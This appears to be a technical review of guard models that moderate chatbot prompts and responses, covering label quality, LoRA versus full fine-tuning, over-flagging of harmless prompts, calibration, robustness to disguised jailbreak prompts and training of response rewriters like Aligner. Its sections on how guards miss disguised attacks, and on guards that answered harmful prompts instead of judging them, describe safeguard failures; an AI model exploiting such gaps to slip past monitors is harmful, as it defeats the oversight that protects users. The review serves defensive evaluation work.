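| Category | Harmful prompts | F1 on prompts | Harmful responses | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 106 | 0.96 | 18 | 0.21 |
| Sexual content | 189 | 0.94 | 58 | 0.46 |
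| Hate | 329 | 0.89 | 37 | 0.35 |
| Violence | 230 | 0.75 | 33 | 0.24 |

Self-harm is the easiest category to detect in prompts and the hardest in responses. Its exact score on responses isn't reliable because the data include only 18 harmful ones, but all four categories show the same steep drop from prompts to responses. The ranking of harms by difficulty therefore differs between prompts and responses, and a guard's results on prompts poorly predict which harmful responses it will miss.

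Violence accounts for the most false alarms in responses, 118 of the 233. Two language models sorted all of GPT-5's grading errors on responses by apparent cause, and a third settled their disagreements. They attributed 143 of the 329 errors to alarming words in safe text. Another 155 involved educational, fictional or similar framing, including 63 of the 76 harms that GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 apparently missed harm in some responses because they sounded educational, and flagged other responses despite their educational framing.

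### Why do some harms score so low?

Rare categories tend to have a lower AUPRC. If 30 of the 3,021 pairs in the BeaverTails-30k test set involved terrorism, a false-positive rate of 2% would produce about 60 false alarms. Precision at that threshold would be at most one third, even if the guard caught all 30. Terrorism's low score could therefore be largely due to its rarity.

In the GPT-5 results, rarity accounts for most of the precision lost between prompts and responses. On prompts, 17.1% of the category decisions were harmful, and the grader had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92. On responses, only 2.9% were harmful, and precision fell to 0.23 and recall to 0.48. The false-positive rate rose only slightly, from 4.1% to 4.8%. If the grader had kept its false-positive rate and recall from the prompts, precision on responses would still have fallen to 0.40 because harms were rarer.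 Rarity doesn't explain why the grader missed more than half of the harmful responses, or why self-harm scored highest on prompts despite being the rarest category there.

Vague definitions probably make some categories harder to detect. BeaverTails defines controversial topics as subjects that "could lead to disagreement or conflict", which could include most political subjects. Its terrorism category includes organised crime, which overlaps with violence, drugs and financial crime, so a crowdworker who has already ticked one of those may not tick terrorism too. Privacy violation has a more concrete definition, with examples such as stalking and doxxing, and ties for the highest score. But non-violent unethical behaviour, which covers anything from lying to spreading rumours, is about as vague as controversial topics and still scores 0.72, though it has the highest false-positive rate in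 the table.

Misinformation is also hard to detect because a false statement about the law can have exactly the same style as a true one. Detecting it requires knowledge of the law, which LoRA-Guard can't look up. If missing knowledge were the main problem, a larger model should do better, and the score does rise from 0.17 to 0.24. However, runs of the same version differed by 0.08 or 0.09, so the rise could be chance. The low scores on culture-adaptive content are also consistent with missing knowledge, since recognising an insult to a particular caste may require knowledge of why the phrase is insulting.

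Even an excellent guard could score as low as LoRA-Guard did on misinformation if the labels were inconsistent. Suppose 400 responses contain false claims about law or safety, and the crowdworkers tick the misinformation box for a random 100 of them. A guard that ranked all 400 above every other text would have a precision of about 0.25 at every threshold, and so about the same AUPRC. We therefore can't tell from LoRA-Guard's score of 0.24 alone whether it fails to recognise misinformation or recognises it better than the crowdworkers did.

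Zaratiana and colleagues found many doubtful labels when they read through GLiGuard's mistakes. One benchmark labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe. Another labels a request for Frodo Baggins's driving licence number as unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation set, GLiGuard missed some texts labelled harmful, and all the ones they examined were personal accounts of injury or self-harm. Whether such accounts are harmful depends on policy. The developers don't say what share of the labels was doubtful, and they had a reason to blame the labels because they were judging their own model's errors, but the labels in the examples they print are hard to defend.

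The existing data aren't enough to tell which of these causes applies to misinformation. To find out, several annotators would need to relabel a few hundred texts from each category. If they agreed with one another and LoRA-Guard still scored 0.24, the guard would be the cause of the low score.

### Labels with severity levels

Severity labels distinguish a passing insult from a call to murder, which an ordinary category scheme would put under the same "hate" label. Hu, Wei and Atluri used four levels (safe, low, medium and high), made by merging pairs of the eight levels in Microsoft's Azure content-safety scale. Annotators rated the severity of each prompt and each response separately in every category, so the team could compare the two.

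The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. In most of the cases where severity didn't change, the prompt was already safe. Among the 854 harmful prompts, 89% received a less severe response. Of the 141 harmful responses, 95 were low severity, 39 medium and 7 high. Sexual content was the most likely to persist, with 25% of sexual prompts receiving a harmful response, compared with 7% to 11% in the other categories.

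Severity also helps to judge what a cheaper system would miss. Suppose an operator checks a response only when the prompt was harmful. That system would miss 32 of the 141 harmful responses, which sounds serious. But 29 of those were low and three were medium, so an operator might accept the risk. (The prompts don't represent normal traffic, so neither do these proportions.)

However, severity on this scale depends heavily on explicit detail, which isn't the same as danger. In one exchange, annotators rated a user's prompt mentioning an interest in bondage medium for sexual content. They rated the response high, though it explained in detail how to avoid injury and keep breathing unobstructed. A rewriter trained to reduce severity might remove the advice that made the response useful.

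Automatic severity grading isn't dependable enough for responses yet, at least in this test. GPT-5's macro F1 across the four severity levels was 0.75 on prompts but 0.36 on responses, and it rated none of the seven high-severity responses as high. An operator who wanted to rewrite mild harms and block severe ones couldn't rely on it to tell them apart. Adding a few labelled examples to the rubric hardly changed the results.

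The "Needs Caution" label in Aegis is a cruder way to record degree. Ghosh and colleagues trained two rank-16 LoRA adapters on Llama Guard, one counting "Needs Caution" texts as unsafe and the other counting them as safe. On OpenAI's moderation set, the two versions ranked texts almost equally well, with AUPRCs of 0.844 and 0.847, but F1 was 0.68 for the stricter version and 0.77 for the permissive one. On the team's own test set, both had an AUPRC of 0.941, but the stricter version had the higher F1, 0.85 against 0.76. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes show the same reversal.

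### Labels written by other models

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model write them instead. GPT-4.1 chose the harm categories for GLiGuard's training data. It received each of these texts already labeled "unsafe" and could not reject that label, so if a harmless text had been mislabeled, it still became an example of a harm such as violence or fraud.

Training a guard on another model's labels doesn't distort its test score if people label the test set, because any mistakes the guard copies will count against it. The score is distorted when the same model labels both sets. If the labelling model is right about 90% of texts and the guard agrees with it on 95%, the guard's reported accuracy is 95%. If the guard's disagreements are unrelated to the labelling model's mistakes, its real accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. A guard that copied the labelling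 model perfectly would score 100% and be right 90% of the time.

IndicGuard may have this problem. Bramhecha and colleagues record whether each label came from a person or from a jury of language models, and their sample record has a human label for the prompt and a jury label for the response. For each language, the dataset has 33,416 rows, including 25,007 in the main training file and 1,964 in the test set. Aegis 2.0 has exactly the same numbers, and IndicGuard also uses its categories, so IndicGuard is very likely a translation of largely the same rows. If so, models wrote most of the response labels in the training data. If the same is true of the test set, the average F1 of 0.885 on responses mainly measures agreement with the jury.

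IndicGuard's data would also contain the repeated prompts that Alderete and colleagues found. Because IndicGuard trains on all its languages at once, a prompt that appears in both the training and test sets could be in the training data in eleven languages, with the same label each time. Where that label conflicts with the one in the test set, the guard would train on eleven examples of an answer that the test counts as wrong.

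## Does a low-rank adapter lose accuracy against full fine-tuning or on unfamiliar text?

Published guards differ in base model, training data and output format, so their scores can't show whether a small adapter is less accurate than a fully retrained model. Alderete and colleagues held these constant in a 2026 comparison and found that a LoRA adapter could match full fine-tuning on text like the training data. On unfamiliar text, guards trained either way flagged far too many harmless prompts.

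### LoRA and full fine-tuning under equal conditions

The team used two models of about 400 million weights each from the Ettin family, an encoder and a decoder (which generates text, as chat models do). The two share their pretraining data, tokenizer and number of layers, and differ only in which tokens each token can attend to and what they learned to predict in pretraining. The team trained both to label user prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 examples from Aegis 2.0. The LoRA adapters had a rank of 16 on every linear layer and about 8 million weights in total, while full fine-tuning changed all 396 million.

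The decoder answered in one of three formats: scores from a classification head, a one-word verdict, or a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The encoder can't generate text, so it used only a classification head. The team trained each combination 15 times with different random seeds, except those with a reason, which it trained nine times. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe prompts that the guard labels correctly, so random guessing gives 50%.

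| Model and answer format | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Decoder, head | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder, verdict | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Encoder, head, tuned learning rates | 84.4 | 84.1 |

The first four rows use learning rates that the team took from earlier research. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) Among those without a reason, full fine-tuning is 2 to 3 points ahead. The team then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder and chose the best using separate validation examples. Both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate, which raised the validation score from 86.6 to 86.8 for full fine-tuning and from 83.6 to 86.9 for LoRA. In 15 new runs at the tuned rates, LoRA was 0.4 points ahead, well within the 2-point margin that the team had set in advance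 for calling the methods equivalent.

LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to a bad learning rate. At five times the original rate, LoRA's validation score fell to 68.0, while full fine-tuning's fell only to 83.2. LoRA also varied more between runs at the original rates. Its 15 encoder runs scored from 77.7 to 84.6 on the test set, while full fine-tuning's scored from 83.9 to 85.2. A developer who ran each method once could have found LoRA anywhere from 0.7 points ahead to 7.5 points behind.

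When both models used a head, the encoder scored about 4 points higher than the decoder under either method, a bigger difference than the one between LoRA and full fine-tuning. This is a disadvantage for guards built on chat models, which are decoders. The team didn't run the full search on the decoder, but halving LoRA's learning rate raised the decoder's verdict-only version to 80.4, within a point of full fine-tuning at its original rate.

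### Why would writing a reason help?

Adding a reason to the training examples raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning's by 1.3. A larger model, Ministral 3 8B, wrote the reason for each training prompt after seeing the human label. The guard writes its verdict before its reason, so the reason can't influence the verdict, and an operator who only needs the verdict can stop the guard after one word.

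To find out where the gain came from, Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA decoder with substitutes for the reason.

| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7 |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3 |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 |

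Extra length alone didn't help. Reasons written for the wrong prompt still provided about half the gain. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and got almost no training signal from it after that, while the varied reasons remained hard to predict throughout training. Alderete and colleagues suggest that a low-rank adapter may depend more on this continuing signal, but they haven't tested this.

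The 4.0-point figure probably overstates the gain. The gain is 2.3 points against the verdict-only decoder trained at half the learning rate, and the team didn't retrain the version with reasons at that rate.

### Rank, layers and forgetting

Alderete and colleagues also review comparisons on other tasks, some of them less favourable to LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) trained models with LoRA and with full fine-tuning to similar accuracy on six classification tasks. LoRA added new directions to the weight matrices, nearly perpendicular to the pretrained ones, and these made the model forget some of what it knew. This could hurt a guard, which needs the base model's general knowledge to judge text unlike its training examples.

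Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) used LoRA to classify patents. Having the model write out the labels was competitive only when a patent could have several labels, and only with at least 100 million trainable weights. A rank-32 adapter on the query, key and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has 19 million. The result may not apply to harm detection, but a developer who wants a small adapter to write out lists of categories has reason to check whether it is large enough.

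Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, and adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning. Rank 256 matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. They also found that closely reproducing the weight changes from full fine-tuning would take 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. Labelling prompts as safe or unsafe seems to need a much lower rank, since rank 16 was enough for the Ettin encoder. It may not be enough for 14 categories, or for misinformation that requires new knowledge.

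The choice of which layers to adapt can matter more than rank. Dettmers and colleagues (2023) found that adapters on the query and value matrices of LLaMA 7B performed worse than full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it, and rank then made little difference. LoRA-Guard adapts only the query and key matrices, so adapting more layers may improve it.

The scaling factor can also keep higher ranks from helping. Kalajdzievski (2023) showed that the usual factor, α/r, shrinks an adapter's gradients as the rank grows, and proposed α/√r instead. Alderete and colleagues used α/√r with an α of 64, which multiplies the correction by 16 instead of 4. The larger multiplier may be one reason their LoRA runs needed a lower learning rate.

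### How two-valued labels erased a third verdict

An adapter can improve a guard's accuracy and still remove something the operator relies on. Jha's 2026 model card, *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, describes a rank-16 adapter for the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters and can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The 11,272 training examples were labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". These are the results on 2,275 test items.

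| | Safe | Unsafe | Controversial | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adapter | 1,290 | 863 | 122 | 71.5% | 8.5% |
| With the adapter | 1,191 | 1,084 | 0 | 79.3% | 8.6% |

Recall rose by almost 8 points with hardly any more false positives. The counts are consistent with a recall that treats "controversial" as unsafe, so the gain doesn't come from relabelling the 122 controversial items. The gain is unsurprising, because the training and test examples come from the same dataset. But the guard's strict and loose modes now give identical results. An operator in loose mode, which treats controversial text as safe, would see the number of flagged items rise from 863 to 1,084.

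Jha trained three adapters, one on the attention layers, one on the feed-forward layers and one on both. All three lost the third verdict, "controversial", so he blames the labels. That explanation is plausible because training rewarded the model only for writing "safe" or "unsafe". Training a fourth adapter on three-valued labels would have tested it directly, but he didn't do this. The experiment is also self-published and covers only one very small model.

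Training examples with one harm category each could do the same to a guard that used to report several.

### Over-flagging on unfamiliar prompts

Alderete and colleagues tested their guards on three datasets they hadn't used in training. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of them disguised. ToxicChat contains real conversations, and OR-Bench contains mainly harmless prompts that look harmful. For comparison, they also prompted Ministral 3 8B to answer "safe" or "unsafe" without training it. The first three columns show balanced accuracy.

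| Guard | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9% |
| Encoder, head, full fine-tuning | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1% |
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1% |
| Prompted 8B, verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6% |

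The trained guards flagged between 27% and 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, while the larger, prompted 8B model flagged 2% to 3%. The 8B model also flagged about 95% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts when asked for only a verdict, so leniency alone doesn't explain its low rate on harmless prompts.

Changing the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the classification heads gave many harmless prompts higher scores than harmful ones. When the team adjusted each head's threshold to match the 8B model's recall, the heads still flagged 30% to 87% of the harmless prompts.

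LoRA isn't the main cause, since the fully fine-tuned encoder also flagged 27%. The training data may be partly responsible. Aegis 2.0 includes a supplementary file that repeats 3,363 unsafe prompts, so 59% of the training examples were unsafe. Size may matter too, since the 8B model is about 20 times larger than the trained ones. It may also have seen the test collections during pretraining. But a large base model isn't enough by itself, since the 8B version of LoRA-Guard flagged half the harmless prompts in OpenAI's moderation set.

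The evidence lacks a comparison between an 8B model with an adapter and the same model with only an instruction. Developers can run this comparison on their own guard by switching the adapter off. They should also test the specific adapter they plan to use, because over-flagging varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 9 to 20 points. Putting the Aegis 2.0 test prompts in capitals lowered the trained guards' accuracy by 8 to 23 points.

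This is the most careful comparison of the two training methods for a guard, but it covers only 400-million-parameter models, one training collection and a safe/unsafe decision about prompts. A rewriting system must classify responses, often into several categories. All six authors list Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring tools, as an affiliation, although the comparison includes none of its products.

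### Must a guard that catches more attacks flag more harmless text?

Kumar and colleagues argue that reducing missed attacks always means more false alarms, lower speed or less usefulness. They tested commercial services, open guards and general chat models with moderation instructions, and report weighted F1 scores. If every prompt in a collection is harmless and a guard passes a share s of them, its weighted F1 is 2s/(1 + s), so a score of 0.82 means that the guard flagged 30% of the prompts. The table converts the reported scores this way, assuming that all the PHTest prompts are harmless and all the WildJailbreak prompts are attacks.

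| Guard | PHTest prompts flagged | WildJailbreak attacks caught | Seconds per attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 9% | 0.07 |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 15% | 73% | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 47% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 64% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 81% | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 69% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 7% | 83% | 1.47 |
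| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 83% | 2.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 25% | 81% | 8.59 |

Telling Gemini to reason step by step raised the share of attacks it caught by 17 percentage points, but also raised the share of harmless prompts it flagged by 23 points. The same instruction made Claude slightly worse on both measures and made it take four times as long. GPT-4o with detailed instructions caught as many attacks as Claude while flagging less than a third as many harmless prompts.

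Moving a single guard's threshold involves a trade-off, but switching to a different guard often doesn't, because some guards are better at telling harmful text from harmless text. The results therefore don't support the strong version of the claim, that every gain must bring a loss. Enkrypt AI's service got a perfect score on a set of long attack prompts that the company assembled itself, so an independent test would be useful.

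### Do guards do worse on new attacks?

Guard evaluations vary widely in datasets and metrics, according to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), so it helps to test many guards on the same prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts hide a harmful purpose behind a plausible professional context. Qwen3Guard-8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that guards have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on them.

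But the two groups aren't comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts are harmless and only 10 of the new ones are. Most guards get nearly all of the harmless public prompts right, so a guard that catches the same share of harmful prompts in both groups will appear to do worse on the new ones. The last two columns below show estimated accuracy on harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's published totals. The estimates assume that each guard did as well on the 10 new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

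| Guard | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The three best guards still show a drop after the correction. Llama Guard 3's drop almost disappears, because that guard missed about four fifths of the harmful prompts in both groups.

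Young recommends Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for new attacks because its accuracy fell least. But its lead over Granite Guardian 3.3 8B on the new prompts is well within the 8.2-point margin of error, and it does much worse on the public prompts.

Some of the misses are also debatable. One of Young's examples of the new prompts asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. The public prompts include jailbreak templates that users had shared online, and Alderete and colleagues point out that such collections contain templates with no harmful request. A guard that checks only for harmful content could reasonably classify these as safe, but Young's scoring would count that as a miss.

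Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%, and some of the answers contained the harmful material the prompt had asked for. Young suggests that both started as chat models and reverted to that role, but he didn't test this. He identified these cases with software that looked for long, conversational output, and he checked only a sample by hand. A guard that uses a classification head to give its verdict can't fail this way, because it doesn't generate text.

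### Specialist language

Technical vocabulary can also make harmful requests hard to recognise. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help with misleading people. Choi and colleagues built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law, and trained a 7-billion-parameter guard model, ExpGuard, on data they had produced in largely the same way as the test.

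| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Choi and colleagues emphasise that ExpGuard beats WildGuard by 15.3 points on responses, but it beats the next best guard by 5.5. When they removed the specialist examples from the training data, ExpGuard's F1 fell to 85.3 on prompts, about the same as WildGuard's, but only to 92.0 on responses. Specialist training therefore explains most of ExpGuard's advantage on prompts and very little of it on responses.

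ExpGuard may do well on responses partly because it learned to tell two models' writing styles apart. One model wrote the compliant responses in the training data and another wrote the refusals. The labels should also be treated with some caution. Several of the paper's authors, who have worked in banking, checked the finance labels, but no doctors or lawyers checked the others.

### Can an operator trust a guard's confidence?

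A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups a guard's N verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of verdicts n_m in each group:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. It has 95% confidence in 60 of them, and 80% of those are right. It has 70% confidence in the other 40, and 70% of those are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9%.

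Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration error of nine guards on 12 collections in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. An operator who treated these scores as true probabilities when weighing misses against false alarms would set the wrong thresholds.

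On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues treat as a warning that its predictions are unreliable. Most of that calibration error must come from underconfidence. With an F1 that high, at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 13 points of the ECE. WildGuard must have been right about many prompts with fairly low confidence. Raising its threshold to reduce false alarms could therefore make it miss many attacks that it currently catches.

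Calibration also depended on which chat model wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's. This favours an adapter that serves a single chat model, because its developer can calibrate it on that model's responses alone.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant T before the softmax. If "unsafe" scores 4 points higher than "safe", its probability is 0.98, and T = 2 lowers it to 0.88. Liu and colleagues chose T for each guard on one small collection and applied it to the others. Average ECE on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but never by more than 3.3 points, and it rose for MD-Judge. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the texts rank by score, so it couldn't have fixed the over-flagging on OR-Bench.

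Liu and colleagues also replaced the chatbot's response with a single space, which can't be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 63% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe and 16% when the prompt was unsafe, so its rating depended partly on the prompt. In a rewriting system, a guard with this weakness could send a good refusal to the rewriter.

### Does a guard share the chat model's blind spots?

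A guard built on the chat model might miss the same harms that the chat model fails to recognise. If the chat model doesn't represent a coded insult as an insult, a small adapter has little information it can use to detect it. However, a chat model may recognise a harmful request and comply anyway because an attacker has exploited its training to be helpful. An adapter trained only to judge could still flag that request.

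Alderete and colleagues, Young, and Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly. A proper test would train two guards on the same data, one built on chat model A and the other on chat model B, and give both guards harmful responses from both models. If a guard shares its chat model's blind spots, it should miss more of the harm in that model's responses than in the other model's.

Liu and colleagues' results include something close to this test. Two of their nine guards come from the HarmBench project, which built one on Llama 2 and the other on Mistral. On jailbreak responses from nine chat models other than Llama 2, the two guards averaged almost the same F1, 91.2 for the Llama guard and 90.7 for the Mistral guard. On responses from Llama 2, the Llama guard scored 70.6 and the Mistral guard 80.0.

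Shared blind spots would produce that pattern, but it is very weak evidence for them. A difference of only two verdicts could produce those two scores. The guards also differ in size, and eight of the nine had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's responses, including WildGuard, which is built on Mistral. The comparison would be worth repeating with a few hundred harmful responses from each chat model.

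## How is a model trained to rewrite a harmful response?

A rewriter takes a prompt x and a harmful response y and writes a safer response y′. A refusal would also be safe, so the harder part is keeping whatever was harmless and useful in y. Developers mostly train rewriters on examples of good rewrites, so what the rewriter learns depends largely on which rewrites count as good.

### The training objective

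Each training example is a triple (x, y, y′), and the usual loss is

L = −log p(y′ | x, y)

The model reads the prompt x and the harmful response y, and the loss covers only the tokens of the rewritten response y′. Ordinary chat training minimises −log p(y′ | x), without y in the input. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted a standard training program to train on rewrites by changing a single line.

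Putting y in the input makes y′ much easier to predict. If y′ has 60 tokens and 50 of them are copied from y, a trained rewriter might give each copied token a probability of 0.99 and each new token 0.2. The 50 copied tokens then add 0.5 to the loss and the ten new ones add 16.1, so 97% of the loss comes from the part that changed. A model that answers x afresh has to predict all 60 tokens without y to copy from. The main argument for small rewriters is that they only need to recognise and fix what is wrong with an answer, not produce the rest of it themselves.

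Ji and colleagues also connect the two losses mathematically. Let π(y | x) be the chatbot's probability of writing y. The chatbot and rewriter together produce y′ with probability

π′(y′ | x) = Σ_y p(y′ | x, y) π(y | x)

This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for the particular y in the training example,

−log π′(y′ | x) ≤ −log p(y′ | x, y) − log π(y | x)

The last term doesn't depend on the rewriter, so training the rewriter lowers an upper limit on the combined system's loss. But the limit is very loose. If y has 100 tokens and the chatbot gave each a probability of 0.5, the last term alone is 69.

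*Aligners* (Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a different mathematical description, representing a chatbot's answer as f(x) + Σ_k θ_k T_k(x), where f is the content, each T_k is a style, and θ_k is how strongly the chatbot tends towards that style. The content is hard to learn because it requires knowledge, while a style is simple. A rewriter receives the whole answer, so it only has to add a change of style. In a simulation, 500 examples were enough to learn the change but too few to learn the whole function. This result was nearly guaranteed because the simulation made each style a constant shift. The formula describes rudeness well but not misinformation, where the content itself is wrong.

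### An edit, a new answer and a refusal

Suppose a user asks why their company has so few women engineers, and the chatbot replies, "Your company may recruit from universities where most engineering students are men. Women also lack the ability to do engineering. You could ask HR to compare application and hiring rates." Only the second sentence is harmful. Here are three safe responses that a dataset might pair with this reply.

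| Kind of training answer | Example | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Your company may recruit from universities where most engineering students are men. You could ask HR to compare application and hiring rates." | Copy the response and remove the fault |
| Independent safe answer | "Job adverts, workplace culture and a lack of role models can all play a part. A mentoring scheme may help." | Answer the prompt again |
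| Refusal | "I can't help with generalisations about men and women." | Stop |

When y′ is an edit of y, a model can only predict it well by reading y closely, finding the harmful sentence and copying the rest. When y′ is an independent answer, y is almost no help in predicting it, so the rewriter can reach about the same loss by ignoring y. Then p(y′ | x, y) is close to p(y′ | x), and the rewriter is producing a new, safer answer to x instead of editing y. Refusals are the easiest to learn because they barely vary, and a rewriter trained mostly on them would throw away the advice about HR every time.

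All three answers are safe, so a safety score can't distinguish among them. The choice also matters more for long responses. If one sentence in a 500-word answer is harmful, the edit keeps nearly all of the chatbot's original answer, while the independent answer keeps none of it.

The edit above deletes the false claim. It could instead replace the claim with a correction, such as a sentence explaining that the gap doesn't reflect ability. That would be more informative, but the rewriter would need to know the facts.

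### Where do the triples come from?

People can write the corrections. Ji and colleagues had annotators write about 27% of the corrections in their dataset, in two stages. An annotator first wrote a harmless version of the answer, then looked at both that version and the original while writing a final version that was also helpful. This is slow work, and the team employed 28 full-time annotators.

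A stronger model can also revise the answers. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%. The remaining 23% may be answers that the team kept because they already met its principles. Both models had instructions to change as little as possible, add no outside information and leave harmless answers alone. However, the one worked example in the instructions changes more than it needs to. In it, a user wants to embarrass someone, and the answer first advises against dwelling on revenge, then suggests ways to take it. The edit removes the bad advice but also rewords the good advice. A model that followed the example more closely than the instructions would rewrite too much.

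Ngweta and colleagues generated all their triples with a model, Falcon 40B. Their prompt for the "ethical" rewriter lists three principles (care, politeness and fairness) and gives five examples, each with a poor response, a critique based on the principles, and a corrected response. Falcon then wrote all three parts for each new question. This produced over 100,000 triples for each kind of rewriter, and changing the kind only required a new prompt. The drawback is that the poor responses only imitate real chatbot failures. In one of the five examples, a user asks for the fastest route from Boston to New York and the chatbot swears at them, which real chatbots don't commonly do.

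The easiest source of training examples is an existing dataset with several answers to each prompt. Campbell and colleagues took prompts from BeaverTails that had at least one safe and one unsafe response, and made a triple of the prompt, an unsafe response and a safe response for every possible pairing. A prompt with three safe and four unsafe responses gives 12 triples. Each unsafe response then has three different target answers, none of them written as an edit of it. They built triples from SafeRLHF in the same way, with one pair per prompt. From HarmfulQA, a set of paired safe and unsafe conversations, they used the first response in each conversation. The three datasets gave them 17,057, 22,349 and 46,549 training examples without anyone writing new responses.

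These are independent answers, so by the argument above, the rewriters should learn to write new answers more than to edit. In one of their HarmfulQA examples, the user asks for help with psychology, the unsafe response brings up manipulating people, and the "correction" is an offer to help. That reply is good, but it keeps nothing specific from the original. This may not matter much for short responses, which contain little to keep.

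### Aligner

Ji and colleagues at Peking University released Aligner in 2024 as a separate model that could correct any chatbot's answers. They trained three sizes, based on Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The prompts came from several public collections. Eight open models wrote the original answers because the team wanted more variety than the existing PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, which all came from Alpaca-7B. After filtering, about 50,000 triples of prompt, original answer and corrected answer remained.

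The model first learned to copy the original answer in a warm-up, using triples in which that answer was also the "correction". It then trained on real corrections. Ji and colleagues compare this with residual networks, in which each layer starts from its input and learns only what to add. The warm-up improved the final results, but the best amount of copying is unclear. Ji and colleagues report a peak at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, yet the most they tested was 25,000, half of a 50,000-example dataset.

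To score Aligner, GPT-4 and human annotators compared each original answer with its correction. The score is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

If there were no draws, a score of 27% would therefore mean that the judges preferred the correction 63.5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the answers became 27% safer. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version on two sets of harmful prompts.

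| Chatbot | BeaverTails, helpfulness | BeaverTails, harmlessness | HarmfulQA, helpfulness | HarmfulQA, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +47.0% | +38.2% | +70.7% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +30.3% | +69.4% | +42.1% |
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | +25.8% | +16.3% | +28.0% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +19.9% | +7.4% | −5.7% | +22.1% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | +2.4% | −6.6% | +4.1% |
| Average of 11 chatbots | +27.6% | +21.2% | +16.1% | +26.4% |

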